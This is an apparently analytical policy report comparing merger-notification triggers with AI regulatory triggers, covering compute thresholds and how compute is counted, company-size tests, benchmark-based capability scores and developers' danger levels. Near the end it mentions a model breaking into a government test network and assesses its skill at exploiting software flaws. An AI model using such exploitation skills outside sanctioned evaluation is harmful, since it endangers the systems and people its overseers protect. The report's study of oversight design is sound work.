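The ICN's objection to using market share as a mandatory trigger has less force in the UK, where notification is voluntary. A company that misjudges its share does not break the law, but the CMA may investigate after the deal has closed and order the company to undo it. In 2025 the British government promised to consult on making the share-of-supply test more predictable.

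The test still misses some deals because both companies must supply the same kind of thing. A company that dominates one market can buy a promising business in a neighbouring market without increasing its share of supply. Since January 2025 a hybrid test has covered such deals. One company, normally the buyer, must have at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of turnover in the UK. The other needs only a link to the UK, such as carrying on some of its activities or supplying customers there.

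This link is much weaker than Germany's requirement of "substantial operations". A weak link is enough in the UK because few companies are large enough to meet the first half of the test. Germany also sets a minimum size for the buyer, but it is far lower, so the condition on the target has to exclude many more deals.

### Digital platforms that report every acquisition

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and sets no threshold for the deal. It applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" because of their size and the number of people and businesses that depend on them. The first six, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned merger or acquisition of control in which the target provides digital services or enables the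 collection of data, even if no merger law requires notification.

The gatekeeper must report a deal before completing it, describing the companies' activities and turnover, the value of the deal and the reasons for it. The Commission passes this information on to the national authorities and publishes a list of the acquisitions every year. It therefore routinely receives the kind of information that the FTC had to demand from five technology companies in 2020.

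Article 14 does not itself start a review or require the companies to wait. A national authority can use the information to open its own case or ask the Commission to take the deal over. Since a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, however, countries with their own merger laws can make such a request only if those laws allow them to review the deal. If a deal is below every national threshold, the Commission may hear about it from the gatekeeper but have no power to examine it under merger law.

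The UK has a narrower duty. Companies it designates under its digital markets law, including Apple and Google, must report deals worth at least £25 million that have a link to the UK. Germany can impose a similar duty on a single company outside the digital sector. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the Bundeskartellamt first used this power in November 2025, when it ordered the Rethmann Group, which owns the waste company Remondis, to notify its future mergers for three years regardless of revenue.

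### What price cannot replace

None of these countries dropped its turnover test when it added a new one. Germany is even raising its turnover thresholds while it widens its price test. Keeping both makes practical sense because they miss different deals. Two established manufacturers can merge for a modest price and still leave customers with one supplier instead of two. A price test would miss that merger and a turnover test would catch it, while the reverse is true of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp.

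Regimes did not all adopt these tests in the same order. Britain had a share-of-supply test from the 1960s, long before it adopted a turnover test, and the American test starts with the size of the deal. Turnover does not always need a supplement. The European Commission considered a price test for EU merger control and did not adopt one.

The case for a second condition is strongest where the new trigger is a price. Turnover within a country shows both that a company is large enough to matter and that it does business there, while price can show only the first. In Germany, most of the early cases under the price test had too weak a connection with the country, so without the condition on domestic operations the authority would have received many more pointless filings. It would also have claimed power over deals that had little to do with Germany, which would be a problem even if the filings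 cost nothing.

A second condition can be a precise number, as in India and Korea. Germany chose a flexible condition to cover software, medicines and industries that do not exist yet, and years of litigation followed. India and Korea avoided much of that uncertainty, but accepted that their thresholds would miss some important deals. Article 14 can work without a condition on the target's location because only a few companies must report and a report does not oblige anyone to conduct a review.

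Training compute has the same limitation as price. A threshold of 10^26 operations identifies a large training run, but not whether the developer will offer the model in a particular country. A government that wanted to require a local connection could count the model's users there, as Korea does, but only after release. During training, it would have to rely on the developer's plans, a difficulty Germany is about to introduce into its own merger rules.

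## Triggers based on training compute and company size

Merger authorities first based notification triggers on company size and later added the price of the deal. The first AI rules, from 2023, instead counted the compute used to train a single model, and American lawmakers have since added the revenue and spending of the company that trains it. Compute is still the only fixed numerical threshold in the European Union's rules.

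### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of GPAI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

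The European trigger is formally based on capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A developer that matched the best models with 8 x 10^24 FLOP would also have to notify, although it would need to compare its model with its rivals' to know this. In practice, most developers will look at the compute figure because they can work it out from their own plans. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported.

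artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* gives the procedure. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. With the notification it may send arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too thin it rejects them, and the model stays in the category. This is a rebuttable presumption with the burden of proof on the developer.

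Suppose a company uses 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performs worse than ones already on sale. The presumption still applies because the company used the compute, but the company has a decent case for rebutting it. It has to notify either way, and a successful rebuttal only spares it the later duties, such as evaluations and risk reduction, which cost most developers more than notifying does.

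Article 52 has no standstill obligation, so the developer may continue training and release the model while the Commission reviews the file. The link to European territory comes from the definition of a provider, which covers companies that place a model on the market. The Act excludes models used only for research before that point. This complicates early notice, because a developer may know that it will pass 10^25 FLOP months before it decides whether to offer the model in Europe.

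### The American rules

The first American compute trigger was the one most like merger notification. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days at full speed. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on any such training planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

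California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York its RAISE Act that December, both with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Both reserve their fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliated companies. Illinois has a similar law. In California, a developer that passes the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it need not give notice that training has begun. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

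Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. In June 2026, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act adopted the states' compute threshold of 10^26. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also added a revenue threshold for any "frontier developer", whereas the state laws apply their basic duties regardless of revenue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the draft appeared.

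The July 2026 version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets one compute threshold and two tiers of company size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Affiliates count, and a company must check its status on the first day of every month.

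| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Company-size condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None |
| US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year, for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year, for the fuller duties |
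| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Bill | 10^26 | $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; then $5 billion and $10 billion |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties that grow with each tier. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also register with a new official in the Department of Commerce, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers would hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. The bill's strongest power, however, would not depend on company size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

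Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into building them, so the government could cap compute as well as use it to decide whom to watch.

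A developer wrongly covered by either bill would face a much greater burden than one wrongly covered by the 2023 executive order, because a licensing rule would make it wait for permission to sell its product, while a reporting rule would have required it to fill in a form. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could also face state and federal triggers at once.

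### How to count the operations

All these laws require a figure for training compute, which does not appear in any company's accounts. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to get it in a study on compute thresholds for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The hardware method starts from the chips used for training. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to the peak of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers.

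1. Together the chips could perform 25,000 x 10^15 = 2.5 x 10^19 operations per second.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they achieve 35% of their peak, the real speed is 8.75 x 10^18 operations per second.
3. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds.
4. The total is 8.75 x 10^18 x 7,776,000, or about 6.8 x 10^25 FLOP.

This run would pass the European threshold on its fourteenth day and never reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. That result assumes 35% utilisation, but utilisation in language model training usually lies between 20% and 60%. At 20% the same chips would perform 3.9 x 10^25 operations in 90 days, and at 60% they would perform 1.2 x 10^26, which is over the American threshold. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot tell whether the model is above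 or below 10^26.

The parameter method estimates training compute from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, so the total is about 6 x parameters x tokens. A model with 10^12 parameters (one trillion) trained on 1.1 x 10^13 tokens takes 6 x 10^12 x 1.1 x 10^13, or about 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP.

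The formula should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion were active for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Using all the parameters would wrongly give 6 x 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

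Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For the two examples above, that is about 6.7 x 10^25. A large gap between the figures would also alert the regulator to a mistake or missing compute.

A factor of 1.4 matters little for a model at five times the threshold, but it can decide whether a model near the threshold is caught. If one method gives 0.9 x 10^25 and the other 1.26 x 10^25, only the second triggers the presumption, though their geometric mean, 1.06 x 10^25, would also just trigger it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers choose their method as long as the estimate is within about 30% of the true figure, and both estimates could meet that standard. Merging companies have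 no such freedom with their audited turnover, but there is no agreed standard method for measuring compute yet.

### Which operations count

It is harder to decide which operations count as training. Recital 111, in the preamble to the AI Act, includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release. Erben and colleagues turn that into a rule that counts computation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

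AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, illustrates the rule. Choosing each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while learning from the move took about 10^11. A regulator that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation used to train the program. Language models now learn partly in a similar way, by generating many attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that succeed, so the question applies to them too.

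Experts and laws differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would exclude it, because a developer can reuse the same text for many models and an auditor can hardly tell who or what produced it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's guidelines also count this compute unless the data is publicly accessible. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, and does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 x 10^25 operations for training and 2 x 10^25 to generate its own training text could therefore be above 10^26 by the European method and have a good argument that it was below 10^26 in America.

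Later changes to a model raise the same difficulty. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer adds to the same running total, before and after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself once it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP without taking on a provider's duties. Few companies that adapt someone else's model come near that amount.

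Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not itemise operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. They also leave out abandoned experiments, which add to a company's knowledge but not to the parameters of the model it releases. Both exceptions make the total easier to calculate but somewhat less accurate.

### When the developer knows

The European two-week notification period starts when a developer "knows" that it will pass the threshold. Renting 25,000 chips for three months takes planning, so a developer can know this before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate from public information about AI companies' planning that a developer is usually sure one to three weeks before the main training run. A developer that was sure three weeks ahead would have to notify at least a week before training, while one that was sure only a week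 ahead could wait until a week after the start.

The law would give much less warning if it did not cover developers who know in advance that they will pass the threshold. The run in the example above passes 10^25 FLOP on its fourteenth day, so a two-week period starting then would end in the fourth week. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, the developer would pass the European threshold in just over three days and the American one in 33.

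A notification before training can contain little about risk, because the model does not exist yet. It can give the number and type of chips, the expected duration and utilisation, and the basic design, which is enough to check the compute estimate. Erben and colleagues therefore propose notification in stages. The developer would first report when it has decided how much compute to allocate, which they put at three to four weeks before training, then send more detail when training ends, and again when the model is final. Their dates are not quite consistent, since a developer that becomes certain only a week before training cannot give three weeks' notice. A regulator that wanted the earlier date would have to ask for notice of plans, as the Department of Commerce proposed in 2024.

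Merging companies also notify before the event, but they already know almost everything the authority will want. They have accounts, customers and internal documents about the deal. An early notice from an AI developer lets the regulator prepare its tests and staff, but the review has to wait for the model.

A single start date for training is becoming harder to identify, because developers increasingly update a model in many small rounds, and each round can use material from the last. Someone has to decide which update takes total training compute past the threshold, and whether the result is a new model that needs a new notification. Mergers have a signing date and a closing date under company law, but AI training has no equivalent unless the regulator defines one.

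### How good a stand-in compute is

Unlike a test score, a compute figure is available before training, and a regulator can compare it with records of chips and electricity. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups. Heim and Koessler emphasized these points in 2024, and Heim repeated them in the Joint Research Centre study.

The evidence that compute also tracks capability comes mostly from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Across 231 language models, text prediction clearly tended to improve with training compute. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. When developers found ways to save compute, they mostly used what they saved to train larger models. If that continues, the newest and most capable models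 will also tend to be the largest, and a compute trigger will catch them.

The relationship is much weaker after pre-training. Developers now train models further on selected examples or with rewards for good answers, and small amounts of compute can bring large gains. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% correct after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They add that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, so a good score on one test may be a poor guide to performance on others.

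The split of compute between the phases has also changed. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, released in 2024, the study estimates that fine-tuning on examples took about 1% of the pre-training compute. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the later phases took about 20% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that they would not have predicted this shift a year earlier, so similar changes could make a statutory definition of training compute outdated.

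The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because it focused on the later phases of training and used a smaller base model. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, OpenAI made a better model with less compute, which supports critics of compute thresholds. A fixed threshold still covers a model that used less compute than its predecessor, as long as the model itself is above the threshold. But if the predecessor was just above a threshold of 10^26 operations, the new model could easily fall below it.

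A trigger based on training compute doesn't count the compute used when people run the model. Reasoning models tend to do better when they work on a problem for longer, so a model's abilities can vary a lot with how much its owner is willing to spend on each question, while its training compute stays the same. Turnover thresholds in merger control have a roughly similar problem, since a small company's sales figures don't change when a rich buyer acquires it, even though the buyer's money can greatly change what the company is able to do.

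The sharpest criticism from policy writers is that the law should regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for this in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, since much of the risk comes from how a company conducts its research, guards its models and uses them internally. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes his objection to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

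The expert group that Newsom then convened viewed training compute more favorably than he had in his veto. It judged compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought lawmakers should combine it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 combined compute with revenue.

Most of these objections lose force if compute only decides who should report. Erben and colleagues would stop trying to match the threshold to a fixed level of capability and use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. The threshold can do this without ranking models correctly, as long as few leading models use little compute. That condition held in 2024 but is less certain after two years in which developers have shifted more of their effort to the later phases.

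### Triggers based on the company

A trigger based on company size avoids most of the problems of measuring training compute. Revenue is already in the company's accounts, and the regulator does not need to know whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, which update created a new model or how heavily the chips were used. The trigger also keeps working if developers find a completely different way to train models.

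A size condition appeals politically mostly because it exempts smaller companies. The press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act's spending tiers by saying that smaller innovators could spend their time building instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempt start-ups. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill with a 10^25 compute threshold, which he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that it would in time "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The same compute gets cheaper every year, so his complaint is reasonable for any fixed compute threshold that stands alone,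 but adding a size condition would answer much of it.

Triggers based on company size can miss companies with little revenue, as WhatsApp showed. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would not be "large". If it had trained a model above 10^26, it would still have to publish a report on it, but it would not have to register, publish a risk framework or undergo an audit. The revenue floor is low, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, but WhatsApp's 2013 revenue of $10.2 million would still have fallen short of that rate. The gap is wider for the top tier, where a company could spend $20 billion on AI and earn $4 billion over three years without needing the outside assessor.

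Spending is the better half of the test because it shows what a developer is putting into its models now, much as a deal's price is a useful guide to a start-up with no sales. But spending is harder to measure than revenue. Under the bill, it counts if it is "attributable" to AI development, training, security or evaluation, whether or not the company treats it as an expense in its accounts. If a data centre trains models at night and answers customers' questions by day, someone will have to divide its cost between the two, which an ordinary audit does not do.

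The closest merger precedent is Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires platforms designated as gatekeepers to report every digital acquisition. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has enough users and either €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU or a market value of €75 billion. The market-value test can cover a highly valued company with modest revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's combination of revenue and spending would miss.

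An equivalent rule for AI would make a few large developers report every new general-purpose model, whatever its compute. It would have covered GPT-5 without anyone having to estimate the model's training compute. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its tiers cover only companies that have passed 10^26 operations, and its duties concern only models above that line. Those duties are also much heavier than the short report that Article 14 requires, which makes it harder to justify applying them to a company's harmless models.

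A company-based rule has the opposite weakness to a compute trigger because it misses what small companies do. Article 14 requires gatekeepers to report their purchases, but it does not apply when a smaller company buys a promising rival. Likewise, a small developer could build something dangerous, perhaps by adapting a powerful open model, without meeting any size test. Newsom's expert group thought general thresholds based on the developer were mostly undesirable for a similar reason, since a company's size is a poor guide to any one of its models.

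### Compute against the yardstick

The table applies California's three questions to both triggers and adds a fourth, on how closely they track harm.

| | Compute trigger | Company-size trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer tell early? | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, from recent accounts |
| Is it simple? | Fairly, except near the line and for synthetic data or updates | Yes for revenue, less so for AI spending |
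| Can an outsider check it? | Partly, through cloud records or two estimates that agree | Yes for revenue, partly for spending |
| Does it track harm? | Loosely, and less well than in 2024 | Poorly for any one model |
| Typical miss | A capable model trained cheaply | A capable model from a small or unprofitable company |
| Typical false alarm | A large model of ordinary ability | A routine model from a large company |

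Training compute is the best trigger for timing, but it is clearly harder to verify than turnover. It can be calculated from either hardware logs or the model's design, so a company that hid compute would have to falsify both consistently. But both sets of figures come from the developer unless a cloud provider or an employee supplies others.

The two measures in the table miss different cases, so combining them looks attractive, but the effect depends on how they are combined. Germany and Austria joined their price test to turnover with an "or", so the price test reduces the misses. The American laws join company size to compute with an "and", so a developer takes on the fuller duties only if it meets both conditions. This reduces false alarms, but the laws miss every case that either measure would miss alone. The fuller duties don't apply to a rich company that trains a model with little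 compute, or to a company with little revenue that trains one with a great deal.

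## Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger would cover a strong model even if little compute went into it or its developer was small. Lawmakers could require a report on any model that reaches a specified level of danger, such as giving real help towards making a biological weapon. They could instead set a threshold score on a broad suite of tests, or cover every model that comes close to the best ones available. The choice affects who does the testing, when the developer learns the result and whether anyone else can check it.

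### The capability test in EU law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the best models available. Article 51 calls for these capabilities to be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The European Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but in July 2026 the article still contained none.

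The Act's capability test also covers developers that match the best models with less compute than the threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set that test aside for now. Until the Commission adopts benchmarks, a developer has to notify only because of the compute it used. New benchmarks do not look imminent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the work to set aside.

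Capability matters more when a developer tries to rebut the compute presumption. Under the guidelines, the developer should support its argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of managing the risk, which comes after classification.

The guidelines also treat "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so a model could qualify one year and not the next. The European Commission's *Recital 111* sets a demanding standard for any future benchmarks, which should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. It also says that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release, which is late for a notification.

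### Putting a number on "high-impact capabilities"

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on how to apply these parts of the Act, including the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues. Another, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), turned the legal definition into a score.

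They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects, with ten possible answers), GPQA Diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then found the weighted combination of the four results that best separated the models. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it gave this formula:

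Score = 2.60 x MMLU-Pro + 3.27 x GPQA + 2.30 x MATH + 1.98 x HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. The formula combines its four results (0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902) into a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high.

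The list shows that a compute trigger can err in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth, well above the line, though its training used only about a third of the EU's compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP by the parameter method, nearly four times the threshold, but scored 0.52, well below the line. If GPT-4o had been the legal reference, a capability trigger would have caught DeepSeek-V3 and left Llama out, while the compute trigger did the opposite.

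Testing is also cheaper than one might expect. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose leaving out benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. A developer would start with MMLU-Pro, which most run anyway, and could stop if the model scored below 65%. Testing would have stopped there for 19 of the 33 models in their sample. This partly answers the objection that a capability trigger forces every developer to test everything, though small developers would still need to run one test to learn that they had nothing to report.

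The method is less reliable for models near the threshold. To check its stability, the researchers added random errors to the results, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. But errors of that size shift a model's overall score by about 0.13, and Mistral Large was only 0.05 below GPT-4o. A developer in that position could pass or fail by chance, much as a developer near the compute threshold could pass or fail depending on how it counts compute.

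Faults in the testing distorted the results more than random error did. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and warn that there may be other such cases, and there almost certainly are. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the competition problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled in a few missing results by statistical estimate, which may explain it. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and a regulator would run the tests more carefully. Still, an honest developer with a badly configured test could conclude that its leading model was among the weakest and report nothing.

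The choice of reference model has a larger effect than either. In February 2025 the reference was GPT-4o. By July the researchers thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have qualified instead of nine. The formula provides a way to compare models, but somebody still has to decide how capable a model must be to qualify.

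### Measuring generality

Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and whether a model is general-purpose also depends on what it can do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It reduces 14 mental abilities, drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, to four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

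Their scale rates a task by the share of people who can do it, so a task is at level 3 if about one person in 1,000 can do it and at level 4 if about one in 10,000 can. A model's level in each area is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and its overall level is the average across areas. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33.

Testers can replace old questions with new ones on the same scale, so a score, unlike a pass mark on a particular benchmark, keeps its meaning after the best models have solved every question in the old set. The scale is weakest at the top, because researchers would have to try a task on around 100,000 people to confirm that it is at level 5, so they have to extrapolate from easier tasks. The strongest models are already in the range that relies on this extrapolation.

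Burden and colleagues found that the threshold mattered a great deal and the method of averaging hardly at all. Of the 15 models they averaged, eight pass at a threshold of 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. They favour a threshold of about 4.0, which they say captures models such as GPT-4o, though their own table puts GPT-4o just below 4.0. Two of the four models that pass at 4.0 are small ones trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller of them has 14 billion parameters and scored 4.13, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 times its size, scored 3.73.

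The Commission's guidelines use a simpler method. They treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate content such as text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, then adjust that classification according to what the model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but does only one kind of task, so it is not general-purpose. The adjustment relies on judgement about the range of tasks rather than a numerical scale, which works for transcription because the model so obviously does only one kind of task.

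### Within a year of the best models

Another way to define the frontier is by time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

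Suppose the best score on a test suite was 60 a year ago and is 80 now. A new model that scores 70 is a frontier model even though it is well behind the leader. If the best score had risen to just 62, only models scoring between 60 and 62 would count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown leaves few systems in scope and fast progress brings in many. Fast progress is probably also when a regulator most wants to hear from more developers.

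The definition has no fixed number to update, but it makes a developer's status depend on what its rivals do. The leader always knows that it is covered, while a company in the middle of the field has to gather other companies' results on the same tests, run in the same way. It can compare itself only with models it knows about. The Frontier Model Forum's definition refers to widely deployed models, and the AI Act's definition of a GPAI model leaves out those still in research, so a much stronger model inside a rival's laboratory would not raise the threshold under either.

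The larger problem is that a model can still be dangerous after better ones appear. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was the first to break into a small test network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A new model with the same abilities in late 2027 would probably be more than a year behind the best and so escape a relative trigger. The danger may well be smaller by then, because defenders will have had time to fix many of the flaws the model could exploit, but a trigger based only on rank would not measure how much danger remains.

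Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers alongside the general one, partly because a specialised model could have a dangerous skill yet score poorly on general tests. They also admit that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

### Danger levels in developers' own frameworks

A trigger based on a danger level would come closest to the harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes such levels as the most common kind of threshold in companies' safety frameworks, which set out how developers will manage severe risks. The forum calls them a compromise because they are more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk itself. Risk here means the probability and size of a disaster, which are hard to estimate because AI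 has no accident record comparable to aviation's.

In these frameworks the company sets the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, and decides whether its model has crossed it. That is reasonable for an internal rule about safeguards, but a notification trigger that worked this way would repeat the weakness of the earlier New York rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that California's SB 53 require developers to publish their capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. This would have been a partial remedy, since outsiders could at least have compared companies' thresholds.

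Writing a common level into law is hard. The bill as it stood that month defined a "dangerous capability" to include expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The weapons clause sets a standard of help, although people will argue about what an expert could do. The cyberattack clause sets no standard, and read strictly it would cover nearly all language models, because almost any of them can draft a convincing fraudulent email. Some companies try to set the level by comparing a model with what is already available. The forum describes thresholds based on whether a model could uniquely enable a particular attack, so a model stops meeting the threshold as soon as another company releases a similar one.

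Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues for testing dangers directly. A model could be behind the frontier in general ability and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon, and a general reasoning test would not reveal this. He proposes a trigger that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. AI models also wrote many of the existing test questions, which can make those questions unreliable.

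To save money, Vanschoren would run the costly safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that their developers intend for high-risk uses. This is sensible, but a mediocre general model with one dangerous skill would not get the safety tests unless its developer declared a high-risk use, and he warns about just this kind of model.

### Hacking and biology tests in 2026

Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and released it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A legal trigger based on "hacking ability" would have to specify which of the two counts. The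 model was clearly exceptional at exploiting flaws, but if the trigger counted finding them, Anthropic and a regulator could have disagreed, on the same evidence, about whether the company had to report.

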